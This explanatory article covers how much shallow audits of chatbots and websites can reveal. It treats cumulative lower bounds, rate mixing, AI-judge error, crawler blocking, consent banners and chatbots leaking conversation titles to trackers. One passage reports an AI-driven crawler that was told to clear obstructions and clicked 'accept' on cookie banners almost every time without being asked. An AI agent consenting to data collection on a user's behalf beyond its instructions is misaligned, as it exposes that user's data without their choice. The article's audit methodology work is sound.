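# Shallow and Deep Audits of Deployed AI Systems

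## When testing only the entry point gives a lower bound

An *audit* is a structured test of a deployed AI system by someone other than the team that built it. Companies release these systems as finished products, such as chatbots, writing tools and assistants that use a web browser on a person's behalf. Researchers, journalists and regulators outside those companies audit the products to learn, for example, how often they give harmful answers or which other firms receive their users' data.

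Suppose an auditor opens a new account on a chatbot, sends one prompt, records the reply and the network traffic, and closes the browser. She repeats this a few thousand times with different prompts and finds that two advertising companies received data and 4% of the replies were harmful. Meanwhile, a customer has talked to the same chatbot every evening for six months. It has stored facts about him, he has connected his calendar to it, and some of his conversations run to eighty messages. Are the auditor's figures a minimum for the whole product, including the way he uses it?

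Urban, Degeling and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Beyond the Front Page* that studies of landing pages alone capture only a lower bound on websites' third-party content. Whether the same holds for AI products depends a good deal on which quantity the auditor reports. Her count of two advertising companies is a lower bound under some conditions, because more testing might turn up a third company but cannot remove the two she saw. The 4% rate of harmful replies is not a lower bound, because the product's overall rate could be higher or lower.

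### Kinds of depth

The *entry point* is the page, interface or setting that a new user meets by default. An *interaction path* is a sequence of steps that starts there, such as logging in, sending prompts and reopening an old chat. A *shallow audit* tests only the entry point, with one or very few steps. A *deep audit* also follows longer or less common paths.

A product can have several kinds of depth at once. Users can click through from a landing page to settings and shared chats. Conversations can run for many turns, each consisting of a user message and the system's reply. Accounts accumulate a history of old chats and stored memories. Users can attach add-ons, such as connected apps or chatbots customised by other people. Some products also work as agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser. An auditor can test one kind of depth extensively and the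 others not at all. For example, a very long conversation from a new account has no account history behind it.

Some deeper parts of a system are also out of reach of the most convenient test software, which usually sends requests through a model's programming interface (API). *FORGETMENOT* (2026) had to automate a web browser to test the long-term memory of five commercial AI agents, because the platforms' APIs did not include it.

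"Deep" can also describe an auditor's access to information inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as third-party evaluation and verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The interaction paths discussed here are ones an ordinary customer could take, so even exhaustive testing of them would not reach systems withheld from the public. As the same paper points out, a developer might run a dangerous system only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails.

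### Lists and totals

Let D be the set of all interaction paths through a product and S the subset that the auditor tested. However she chose the paths, her results on S give a lower bound for any *cumulative measure* on D, meaning a quantity that testing more paths can only raise or leave unchanged. For example, if F(S) is the list of companies that received data on the tested paths, then F(S) ⊆ F(D). The severity of the worst reply on S is also a lower bound, because the maximum over a larger set is at least as large. The total number of harms on S is one too, since no path contributes a negative number.

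Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make this argument about capabilities. A system that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with another method. The resulting lower bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With different supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% was a correct lower bound on what the model could do with the best available method, but a poor guide to how much protection people needed.

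### Rates

A *rate* is a share or an average over uses. If path i accounts for a share wᵢ of all uses and has harm rate rᵢ, the product's overall rate is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with the weights wᵢ adding up to 1.

Adding a path to the test adds a term to the average, but it also reduces the weight of the paths already there. The average can therefore rise or fall, and knowing that S is a subset of D is not enough to tell which.

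*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) builds on the same sum, which software engineers have long used to estimate failure probabilities. Engineers call the weights an operational profile, meaning the distribution of demands placed on a system in use. The profile depends on the users as much as on the software, so two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates.

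In practice, a long list of faults can add very little to the failure rate. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. A deep audit that uncovered the hundred rare faults would make the product's list of known faults much longer but barely change its failure rate.

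In one experiment, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the assumed mix of two reading-comprehension tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Its simple weighted average is about 87% if the harder test makes up a tenth of the work and about 59% if it makes up nine tenths. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly, and its inferred reliability changed little. How misleading a shallow rate can be therefore depends on both how much the paths differ and how many the auditor left out.

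### A worked example

Suppose a product's entry point accounts for 70% of uses and has a harm rate of 4%. The auditor has measured that rate correctly but knows nothing about the other 30% of uses. The figures below show the harm per 1,000 uses under two assumptions about the deeper paths.

| | Uses | Harms if the deeper rate is 1% | Harms if the deeper rate is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry point | 700 | 28 | 28 |
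| Deeper paths | 300 | 3 | 30 |
| Whole product | 1,000 | 31 (3.1%) | 58 (5.8%) |

The shallow audit's 4% harm rate is higher than the overall rate if the deeper paths are safer (3.1% overall) and lower if they are riskier (5.8% overall). In both cases, the total number of harms is at least the 28 at the entry point.

If w is the share of uses on deeper paths, the overall rate minus the entry-point rate equals w × (deeper rate − entry-point rate). The entry-point rate is therefore a lower bound on the overall rate exactly when deeper paths are, on average, at least as harmful as the entry point. That may well be true of a given product, but it is an empirical claim that the subset argument doesn't establish.

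If a customer returns for months and only 5% of his uses resemble the auditor's test, his rate is about 1.2% with the safer deeper paths and 9.7% with the riskier ones. The auditor's 4% is too high for him in the first case and too low in the second.

The overall harm rate has a lower bound that requires no assumption about the deeper paths, and it is below 4%. The calculation comes from the econometrics of missing data, and Manski (2026) sets it out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. If the unobserved 30% of uses can have any harm rate from zero to one, the overall rate lies between 0.7 × 4% = 2.8% and 2.8% + 30% = 32.8%. The width of that interval equals the share of uses that nobody observed. Testing a million more prompts at the entry point would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not reduce the 30-point gap.

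Anyone who reports 4% as the rate for the whole product implicitly assumes that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible for passively observed data. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the interval. For example, if an auditor could defend the claim that deeper paths cause harm in at most 10% of uses, the upper bound would fall to 5.8%.

To calculate even the 2.8%, the auditor has to know that the entry point accounts for 70% of uses, which outsiders often won't know. Without that share, she can still report the harms she saw, the companies she saw receiving data, and the rate on the path she tested.

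### What can break the bound

The subset argument works only if the measure is cumulative. The findings must also be real, the audited product must be the version under discussion, and the auditor must receive what users receive.

Mistaken findings are probably the easiest way to lose a floor without noticing. Auditors who collect thousands of replies often have another language model judge them, and judges make errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that labels replies as correct or incorrect, and it works equally well for harm. If θ is the true harm rate, the rate that the judge reports is

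p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the judge for the invented product has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of harmful replies, and 98% specificity, meaning it leaves alone 98% of harmless ones. At the entry point it flags 5.5% of replies, or about 39 per 1,000 uses of the whole product. With the safer deeper paths, the product causes only 31 harms per 1,000 uses in total. The supposed lower bound of 39 is therefore above the true value, even though the judge is right about the great majority of replies.

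Rare harms make this worse, because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones. In a calculation from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), one item in a thousand violates a policy and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. About half of the flagged items are then false alarms.

Missed harms are less of a problem for a lower bound than false alarms, because they can lower it a lot but it stays valid. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught roughly 18% to 22% of defect patterns in a commercial agent. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the paper's calculation puts the true share between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed rate of false alarms. An auditor who wants a lower bound should therefore prefer a strict test that misses some harms to a generous one that reports harms that didn't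 occur. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect the limits of an assignment, takes this approach. Its AI judge flags too much, so its lower bound counts only the violations that a mechanical check confirms.

Versions matter because AI products change without much notice. Zhao includes the model's weights, the hidden instructions the company gives it, retrieval, filters and routing in the system under test, and a change to any of them can make earlier evidence out of date. A company that received data in March may have stopped receiving it by June. The March finding still belongs on a list of companies that *ever* received data, but it can't count toward a lower bound on the companies that receive data now. A deep audit that takes weeks has the same problem, because the product may change between the first path tested and the last.

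Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, show how much work it takes to hold these conditions steady. They created new accounts on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turned off memory and chat history, and sent every query in a fresh chat. They kept the network and subscription tier fixed. To guard against updates mid-test, they waited until all parallel sessions were ready and then submitted the prompts within seconds of one another. They still could not rule out undisclosed experiments in which a company showed different variants to different accounts. Most of these controls also remove depth. Testing without memory, history or earlier turns makes the results easier to repeat, but it also makes the account very different from that of the six-month customer.

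A company might also deliberately treat auditors differently from users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises this case with two models, one that a platform exposes to its users and a manipulated one that it exposes to the auditor. Something similar has reportedly happened with advertising. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the searches that people in Japan used to find scam ads in the company's public ad library, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. This made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing look cleaner. Meta disputes this reading of the documents, and its spokesman told The Blaze that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading.

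Such treatment weakens a lower bound if it hides things from the auditor, and can invalidate it if it shows her things that users don't see. An auditor who sees a cleaned-up version will find fewer scam ads, but each one she finds is still real, so her count remains a lower bound. Her estimate of the share of ads that are scams becomes unreliable, however. If a website instead loads a security company's code only for visitors that look automated, a crawler will list a third party that ordinary users never contact. An auditor who tests a home-made copy of a chatbot runs the same risk. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) accepts copies as a fallback when testing the real product costs too much, but warns that a copy built without the original's system prompt is unlikely to resemble it closely.

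### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no harm yields a lower bound of zero, which adds no information. It can still support an *upper* limit, but this relies on statistics instead of the subset argument. If a harm has probability p on each use, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. They state it for n above 30 and credit it to Hanley. An auditor who sends 300 prompts and sees no harmful reply can put the 95% upper limit at 1%.

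That limit covers only what she sampled. In drug safety, where regulators require the rule, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* bases n on the patients in the trial and notes that analysts can calculate separate limits for age or gender subgroups. Auditors can similarly calculate separate limits for interaction paths. For the invented product, 300 trials without harm at the entry point put the upper limit on the harm rate there at 1%. With nothing known about the other 30% of uses, the upper limit for the whole product is 30.7%.

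The sample can be narrower than it looks even on a single path. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording harmful queries without changing their meaning changed the probability of a harmful output so much that an estimate from one query did not indicate the model's general behaviour. Three hundred repetitions of one prompt therefore limit the harm rate for that prompt only. Trials that share an account or a conversation also may not be independent, and 300 such trials would carry less information than the formula assumes. The rule also assumes that the auditor would notice any harm. If her judge catches only one harmful reply in five, 300 clean results support a limit of about 5%, and she needs human-checked examples to confirm that the judge catches even that many.

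A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators sent. If the true rate is one harm in a thousand uses, an auditor who runs 300 independent trials has a 74% chance of seeing no harms, while a million uses would produce about a thousand.

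## Websites: landing pages, internal pages and human browsing

The claim that shallow tests give only a lower bound comes from research on websites. Researchers usually study online tracking by sending a crawler, an automated browser, to thousands of sites. Many have loaded only each site's *landing page* (its root page) and skipped its *internal pages* (all the others). Later comparisons consistently found additional tracking companies on internal pages, but differed on whether a typical internal page has more tracking than the landing page. A crawler that explores a site thoroughly can also record tracking that few people encounter.

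### What a crawl records

When someone opens a news site, the site's server returns the page with instructions to fetch images, fonts, adverts and scripts. Many of these come from *third parties*, companies other than the site's owner. A server can attach a *cookie* to its response. The browser stores this short piece of text and sends it back with later requests. If the cookie contains a unique identifier, the company that set it can recognise the browser on its next visit. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (Demir, Theis and colleagues, 2022) explains how advertising companies use third-party cookies to follow people from site to site. A *tracker* is third-party code that records visits or actions for advertising, analytics or session replay, which reconstructs what a visitor did on a page.

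A research crawler opens pages in a real browser with extra logging. Demir and colleagues used OpenWPM, a common tool that controls Firefox, and logged every request and response and everything that pages stored in the browser. Researchers then compare the domains in these logs with public lists of trackers and their owners.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as a third party. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) audited 998 websites from California. Under the conventional definition, a cookie is third-party if its domain differs from the site's, and 4.3% of the cookies qualified. But an advertising company's script can also write a cookie under the domain of the site it runs on. Classifying cookies by whose code wrote them raised the third-party share to 40%.

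### More cookies on internal pages

Urban and colleagues started with 10,000 popular sites in 2019. For each one they gathered links and chose up to 100 internal pages at random, then crawled the same pages from Germany and, through a VPN, from the United States and Japan. About 9,300 sites responded in each region, with 530,000 to 561,000 internal pages.

They chose 100 internal pages per site after a pilot on 100 sites, in which they visited from 25 to 1,000 internal pages per site. The mean number of cookies settled at about 50 once they reached 100 pages. The pilot also showed that a browser with cookies already in it received 27% more cookies than an empty one, so they filled the browser in advance for the main crawl to see as many cookies as possible. Their absolute numbers are therefore probably higher than a fresh browser would have recorded.

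In the main crawl, landing pages set 55 cookies on average and internal pages set 78, which is 42% more. The paper gives the increase as 36% in one place and "over 45%" in another without explaining the difference, so the two means are safer to use. Of the cookies whose purpose the team could classify, 99% served advertising or tracking.

Because 55 and 78 are averages per page, they could have come out the other way round, and in some later studies they did. Urban and colleagues also report some cumulative results, which are more modest. Only 2.5% of sites had trackers on internal pages but none on the landing page, so checking the landing page was nearly always enough to tell whether a site used trackers at all. The researchers also looked for a popular script for *fingerprinting*, which recognises a device by its technical properties instead of a stored cookie, and found just 13 domains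 that used it only on internal pages.

The team also used its data to repeat the main analyses of nine earlier studies, most of which had covered landing pages alone or with a handful of internal pages. Seven gave similar results when repeated at the original depth. When the team added the remaining internal pages, six of the nine gave different results, according to the ticks in the replication table. These six include studies of trackers and of companies that match their cookies with one another. (The running text says that the table's crosses mark the different results, but the ticks fit the results that the paper describes as larger on internal pages.) The three without a tick include a finding that Europe's data protection law had no definite effect on the use of third parties. Urban and colleagues do not claim that these replications are sound or complete, so the table is better evidence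 that conclusions can change than of how often they do.

### Fewer trackers per page, more per site

Aqeel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On Landing and Internal Web Pages*, assessed how much the habit of testing landing pages had undermined earlier research. They searched 920 papers from five networking conferences and found 119 that used a standard list of popular sites. They judged that nearly two-thirds of these needed revision (30 major, 48 minor) before their claims would apply to internal pages. They call these ratings coarse and subjective, and many of the papers concerned loading speed rather than privacy.

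They then compared landing pages with up to 19 internal pages on each of 1,000 sites. Here the landing pages had *more* tracking. At the 80th percentile, a landing page made 28 tracking requests and an internal page made 20. On about a tenth of sites, the landing page had trackers and the internal pages had none. One plausible reason is that landing pages were bigger, with 24% more objects on average.

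In the same crawl, the median site's internal pages together contacted 18 third-party domains that its landing page did not. On a tenth of sites, the internal pages contacted 80 or more such domains. The crawl also found 170 sites that had an encrypted landing page but at least one unencrypted internal page.

Aqeel and colleagues therefore criticise earlier landing-page studies. They expect a well-known history of web tracking to have overestimated tracker activity, and studies that map a site's suppliers to have underestimated how many there are.

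Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Cookieverse* that neither landing pages nor internal pages consistently set more third-party cookies. They visited 300 sites from eight locations on six continents, with up to ten internal pages per site. In all eight locations, 12.7% of sites set more third-party cookies on the landing page and 14.7% set more on internal pages. The split varied by location: from the eastern United States, 32% of sites set more on the landing page and 22% set more on internal pages, while from Germany 29.7% set more on internal pages.

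Dawoud and colleagues sampled up to five internal pages per site to check whether homepages were representative. With default browser settings, an internal page set 0.55 fewer third-party targeting cookies than the homepage (95% interval 0.36 to 0.75). Internal pages also set fewer of these cookies under the five other privacy settings they tried, although with an ad blocker the difference was close to zero and its interval included zero.

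They also found that the homepage contained 87% to 90% of the trackers on a typical internal page, depending on the settings, but only 78% to 83% of those on all of a site's sampled internal pages taken together.

| | Internal pages per site | A typical internal page compared with the landing page | Found only on internal pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban and colleagues | Up to 100, random | More cookies (78 against 55) | Any trackers at all, on 2.5% of sites |
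| Aqeel and colleagues | Up to 19, from search results | Fewer tracking requests (20 against 28 at the 80th percentile) | 18 third-party domains on the median site |
| Rasaii and colleagues | Up to 10, random | Mixed, and dependent on location | Not reported |
| Dawoud and colleagues | Up to 5, random | 0.55 fewer targeting cookies | About a fifth of the trackers on internal pages |

### Why both can be true

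Suppose a homepage contacts ten trackers and each of five internal pages contacts eight. Seven of those eight also appear on the homepage, and the eighth appears on no other page. Each internal page then has fewer trackers than the homepage, but the site as a whole uses fifteen. An auditor who tested only the homepage would overestimate the number of trackers on a typical page and underestimate the site's total.

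More generally, if tracker j appears on a share qⱼ of a site's pages, a page chosen at random has on average

Σ qⱼ trackers,

while n pages chosen at random reveal on average

Σ [1 − (1 − qⱼ)ⁿ] different trackers.

The first sum doesn't depend on how many pages the auditor visits, but the second can only grow as the auditor visits more. A tracker that appears on 5% of pages has a 23% chance of appearing in a sample of five pages, 64% in a sample of twenty, and 99% in a sample of a hundred.

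This makes it hard to say how many pages are enough without knowing what the auditor wants to measure. Aqeel and colleagues crawled five sites more thoroughly, sampled 500 pages from each, and concluded that 19 random pages would have given much the same medians for page size and number of objects. That result supports using small samples to estimate medians but not to list trackers, because a tracker on one page in a hundred has almost no effect on a median. The PrivAudit crawl, with five pages per site, would also miss most trackers that rare. With more pages, the homepage's share of the combined list would probably have fallen below 78%.

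The choice of pages also matters, because popular pages are the better sample for estimating what visitors usually meet, while rarely visited ones are more useful for completing a list. Aqeel and colleagues took their pages from Google results because search engines favour pages that people look for and click on. The other three teams picked at random, mainly from links on the landing page. Researchers also disagree about which pages belong to a site. Rasaii and colleagues had planned to use the list of internal pages that Aqeel and colleagues publish, but they rejected more than half of its entries as not really internal, including Google's mail service, which the list treated as part of google.com.

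Dawoud and colleagues give a different reason to discount the additional trackers: most of them, they argue, vary at random between visits, so the figure for a typical page is a better guide to whether homepages are representative. Adverts do change a lot between visits, because advertisers bid for each space as the page loads. Urban and colleagues found that about half of the chains through which one third party loads another changed between visits. A tracker that an auditor first sees on the fifth internal page might also have appeared if she had reloaded the homepage five times.

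This is a good objection to the idea that internal pages have trackers of their own, but a weaker one to counting those trackers, since a company that receives a visitor's data by chance has still received it. Reloading the landing page also doesn't seem to fully replace visiting internal pages. Aqeel and colleagues loaded each landing page ten times, and the median site still had 18 third-party domains that appeared only on internal pages. Their comparison somewhat favours the internal pages, which had up to nineteen loads per site against ten for the landing page.

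### Refusals after the landing page

A deeper crawl also gives a website more chances to detect that the visitor is a machine. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences on 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. The researchers ran four conventional crawlers, which follow links in the order they find them, and two AI-driven ones, in which a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, selects where to click. Of the AI-driven crawlers, browser-use reads a text version of each page, while SuperScraper works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard through the operating system. Both were instructed to visit ten pages per site, prefer internal links and dismiss anything that obstructed the page.

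The researchers counted a refusal whenever a server answered a page request with the standard code for "forbidden" or "too many requests". The crawlers had similar refusal rates on landing pages, between 5.3% and 8.1%, but differed on internal pages. On sites where each crawler recorded at least six pages, the basic Chromium crawler met refusals on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of pages two to six. The landing-page figure is low partly because a site that refuses a crawler immediately will rarely yield six pages. Refusal rates did not rise this way for the AI-driven crawlers or for the 26 people the researchers recruited to browse some of the same sites. Those people met refusals on at most 0.4% of internal pages.

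The rise in refusals came mostly from the browser automation software, not the AI model. The basic crawler used Playwright, a popular program for steering browsers. When the researchers replaced it with Patchright, a version modified to be harder to detect, the average rise fell from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8. Simulated mouse movements and a disguised browser profile barely helped. Refusals were also much more common on internal pages served through Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other sites (21.6%, against 4.3% elsewhere).

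An auditor who checks only that her crawler can open landing pages could therefore miss the problem. Each refusal removes an observation, and these losses accumulate among the internal pages that a deep audit is supposed to add. In this study, the refusals had little effect on the tracker counts. With Patchright, the crawler opened more pages but recorded 0.99 times as many tracker organisations as it had without it. Refusals are thus unlikely to explain much of the disagreement among the earlier studies, although those studies used other software and ran in other years.

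### Accepting the consent banner

Depth also includes what a visitor does on a page. To separate this from the choice of pages, Sakib and colleagues sent a conventional crawler to every address that the AI-driven crawlers had opened. On the same pages, browser-use recorded 6.00 tracker organisations per page against the conventional crawler's 4.01, or 1.5 times as many. SuperScraper recorded 7.24 against 4.29 on its own set of internal pages, or 1.7 times as many. The difference remained when the researchers excluded every page where either crawler had been blocked.

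Much of the additional tracking seems to come from consent banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept or reject cookies. Pages with a commercial consent system made up 28% of those compared but accounted for 62% to 65% of the additional tracker organisations. In a separate run on 445 sites, browser-use made 201 explicit "accept" clicks, 47 weaker ones such as "OK", and a single rejection. Nobody had asked it to consent to tracking, but it had been instructed to clear obstructions, and accepting is often the quickest way to remove a banner.

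In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, an average of 9.2 new third-party domains delivered scripts, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. Time and activity alone did not produce this increase, since a conventional crawler that clicked on links and stayed longer on each page recorded no additional trackers.

Rasaii and colleagues had already measured the effect of consent on a larger scale. They ran a tool that finds banners and clicks either "accept" or "reject" on 10,000 popular sites. When the tool visited from Germany, accepting raised the number of third-party cookies to 5.5 times the number before the click, on average. The typical number of tracking cookies rose from zero to seven after acceptance and stayed near zero after rejection.

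The effect of consent depends on the law where the visitor is. European rules require consent before a site sets most cookies, whereas California lets sites collect data until the visitor opts out. Dawoud and colleagues found banners on only 239 of their sites. Among those subject to California's privacy law, accepting raised the median number of cookies from 23 to 27, and rejecting lowered it to 22. Sites had set most of the cookies before the visitor made a choice. Sakib and colleagues also crawled mainly from the United States, and they expect that consent could matter more in Europe.

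Crawlers that ignore banners therefore miss anything that loads only after consent. Urban and colleagues and Demir and colleagues both used such crawlers, and both describe their results as lower bounds partly for this reason, even though they visited many internal pages. In this respect, a crawl of a hundred pages that never clicks anything can be shallower than a visit to a single page that includes accepting the banner.

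An auditor who tries both accepting and rejecting a site's cookies, then combines the results, will have a longer list of companies that can receive data from the site. But a visitor who always rejects cookies may never send data to some of those companies, so the combined list isn't the minimum set of companies that receive her data.

### What people met

Sakib and colleagues compared crawls with actual browsing by 26 participants. They gave each participant 15 sites and asked them to browse naturally, visiting at least ten internal pages on each. A browser extension recorded the same kinds of data as the crawlers did. Together the participants opened 4,353 pages on 415 sites.

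The researchers used two measures on the pages that both people and crawlers had visited. *Recall* is the share of trackers in people's visits that the crawler also recorded. *Precision* is the share of trackers the crawler recorded that also appeared in people's visits.

| | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-driven crawlers | 82–87% | 48–49% |
| Conventional crawlers | 58–68% | 65–70% |

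The conventional crawlers missed about a third or more of what people encountered. The AI-driven crawlers missed much less, but about half of what they recorded did not appear in people's visits.

The two measures also determine the totals. If people recorded P trackers and the crawler recorded C, the number they have in common equals both recall × P and precision × C, so

C / P = recall / precision.

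For browser-use, dividing recall by precision gives 0.82 / 0.48, or about 1.7 times as many trackers as people encountered. The conventional crawlers' recall and precision were close together, so their totals were close to the human total. That agreement is misleading, because a crawler can miss a third of the trackers people encountered, record a similar number that people did not encounter, and still reach about the same total.

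Part of the excess came from how long the crawlers stayed. People spent a median of 6.8 seconds on the pages that browser-use also visited, while browser-use stayed for 26.6 seconds. When the researchers cut the crawler's records to the length of the matching human visit, its ratio fell from 1.71 to 0.95, which eliminated the excess. The same adjustment reduced SuperScraper's ratio from 1.76 to 1.28. Consent probably explains some of what remained, but the researchers could not test this directly because they did not log which banners their participants accepted.

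The precision figures also depend on the size of the human sample. Twenty-six people will not have encountered every tracker that human visitors encounter on these pages, especially if adverts rotate, so a larger sample would have found some of the trackers now counted as absent from human visits. The 48% therefore applies only to these visits, and it doesn't show that the other 52% never reach anyone.

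Even so, the results limit the conclusions a deep crawl can support. The trackers that browser-use recorded were real, and they belong on a list of companies the site can send data to when a visitor stays for half a minute and accepts the banner. But many ordinary visitors encounter fewer trackers, so an auditor shouldn't present that number as a minimum. Sakib and colleagues suggest using an AI-driven crawler, with a log of its clicks, to find tracking that interaction can trigger. For estimates of typical exposure, they suggest limiting each visit to human length and fixing a consent policy that matches the users in question.

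In a 2025 comparison by Annamalai and others, cited by Sakib and colleagues, an automated crawl missed fingerprinting on 45% of the websites where 30 participants had encountered it. But automation can also provoke the fingerprinting that an auditor is trying to measure. In one test, SuperScraper recorded scripts querying the computer's graphics hardware on 1.3% of pages when the browser started normally, and on 44.8% of the same pages when Playwright started it. Scripts from the same Google advertising servers ran in both cases but made the query only in the second, which suggests a check for bots. Crawler detection doesn't explain all such queries, though, because participants also encountered them on 17% to 20% of the pages that both they and the AI-driven crawlers visited.

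### Pages behind a login

Almost none of this evidence covers pages that require an account. Aqeel and colleagues left them out and warned that such pages, like a Facebook news feed, might differ drastically from public ones. Annamalai and others listed authentication, bot detection and scripts that wait for interaction as reasons their crawl missed so much fingerprinting.

In one recent check, logging in to a website usually revealed no additional endpoints (addresses to which the browser can send requests). In *Fetch Me If You Can*, Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues (2026) studied Fetch Metadata, a browser security feature that tells a server where a request came from so that the server can reject suspicious ones. Their main survey covered a million sites without logging in. To see what it had missed, they took 100 sites that accept Google accounts and used a partly manual method, inspired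 by earlier work by Rautenstrauch and others, in which a person registers and signs in before the crawler takes over. On 79% of the sites where this worked, the crawler found no more endpoints than it had without an account.

That result supports the researchers' decision to run their survey without logging in, but it is weak evidence about tracking. They compared the number of endpoints, so a site that replaced twenty public addresses with twenty private ones would count as unchanged. They also didn't measure which third parties received data after login. The method failed on 39 of the 100 sites, most often because the site detected the automated browser. Some sites showed puzzles that the researchers could not get past, and on others the login failed. The sites with the strictest login protections are therefore probably missing from the comparison.

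## Chatbot websites: one prompt compared with a whole session

Most chatbots require an account to open their chat pages, so crawls of public websites rarely reach them. Two research teams audited such pages in the spring of 2026. One sent a single prompt to each chatbot. The other created an account, sent one prompt in each of two chats and switched between the chats. Both found chatbots sending details of conversations to advertising and analytics companies. The team that ran longer sessions recorded some leaks that a single prompt might miss, but depth explains fewer of the differences between the two audits than a reader might assume from the headline numbers.

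### One prompt on twenty chatbots

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 popular chatbots, each from a new account in a fresh browser. They chose it because it combines a health question with an implied location. They recorded the network traffic from when the site loaded until the reply was complete. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, words from the prompt, the chat's title and address, and the account's name and email, including compressed and hashed versions of each.

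Seventeen of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one third party, and together they contacted 47 outside companies. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini uses Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count it as a third party because Google owns both.

A chatbot website can contact an outside company without revealing what the user asked. Fifteen chatbots sent outside companies the address of the conversation or an identifier for it. (The paper's summary table lists Gemini among the fifteen, so fourteen may be the better count.) An identifier usually contains no text from the chat, but it lets the recipient recognise the same conversation later.

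Six chatbots sent readable text from the conversation to third parties. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the whole prompt and parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. Kimi, Claude and Manus sent the prompt or a word from it in the page title. Genspark also put the full prompt into a request to Google Maps to display a map of nearby pharmacies.

### Sessions with several steps

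Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) audited 42 platforms between 6 and 20 May for *Penny for Your Prompts*, a conference paper released in October 2026. Of these, 25 were general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers ran each session by hand. On the general-purpose chatbots they created an account, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat, asked for a dentist in one of the city's neighbourhoods, and switched between the two chats. They accepted every cookie banner. On the specialised platforms they asked about more sensitive matters, such as anxiety symptoms or immigration status.

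They found 21 platforms sending conversation titles to trackers and nine sending the user's exact prompt. Both totals include iAsk twice, once for its study assistant and once for its companion mode.

Nineteen of the 21 also sent the user's email address to a third party, sometimes in hashed form. On 15 of them, a single company received both the email and the conversation title or prompt. Three platforms put both in the same request, and five more sent them in separate requests that shared an identifier such as a cookie. On the other seven, the researchers saw no common identifier, though the company could still try to match the requests by IP address or browser fingerprint.

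The one-prompt audit reported a higher rate than the audit of longer sessions, 17 of 20 chatbots against 21 of 42, but it used a broader measure. Jazlan and colleagues counted any contact with a third party, while Bekos and colleagues counted only titles and prompts that reached trackers. If we count only readable text and titles, the totals are six of 20 chatbots in the one-prompt audit and 13 of the 25 general-purpose chatbots in the longer sessions.

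### How a title reaches a tracker

Most of these leaks come from ordinary web analytics working as designed on an unusual kind of page:

1. The user asks for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. The chatbot replies and generates a short title for the conversation, perhaps "Dentists in Riverside".
2. The website displays that title in the sidebar and also stores it in *document.title*, the browser property that holds the name on the tab.
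3. The user starts another chat, then clicks the dentist conversation in the sidebar. The site swaps in the old messages without loading a new page, but it changes the address and sets *document.title* to the dentist title again.
4. A tracking script treats the change as a new page view. It reads the page's title and address, as it would on any site.
5. The script sends both to the tracking company, usually with a cookie that identifies the browser.

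Through the same steps, a tracking company learns what a user asked a chatbot about, just as it learns that someone looked at running shoes on a shop's website.

Submitting the prompt often isn't enough because the script may record its first page view before the title exists. Kimi, Genspark and DeepSeek set the title quickly enough for the first page view to include it.

Some leaks don't depend on the title. You.com puts the prompt in the page's address, so Google's advertising script receives it as soon as the user submits it. Clarity reads text throughout the page, including in the box where the user types. On Manus, the analytics service Amplitude logs the text of whatever the user clicks, including conversation titles in the sidebar. An auditor has to click an old chat to trigger this leak.

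### Which step triggers the leak

Bekos and colleagues tested five actions separately on nine chatbots to find out which ones mattered. They used a modified Chromium browser that logs what each script reads and sends. The sessions for reopening a chat, scrolling and clicking also began with a new prompt, but the deletion session did not.

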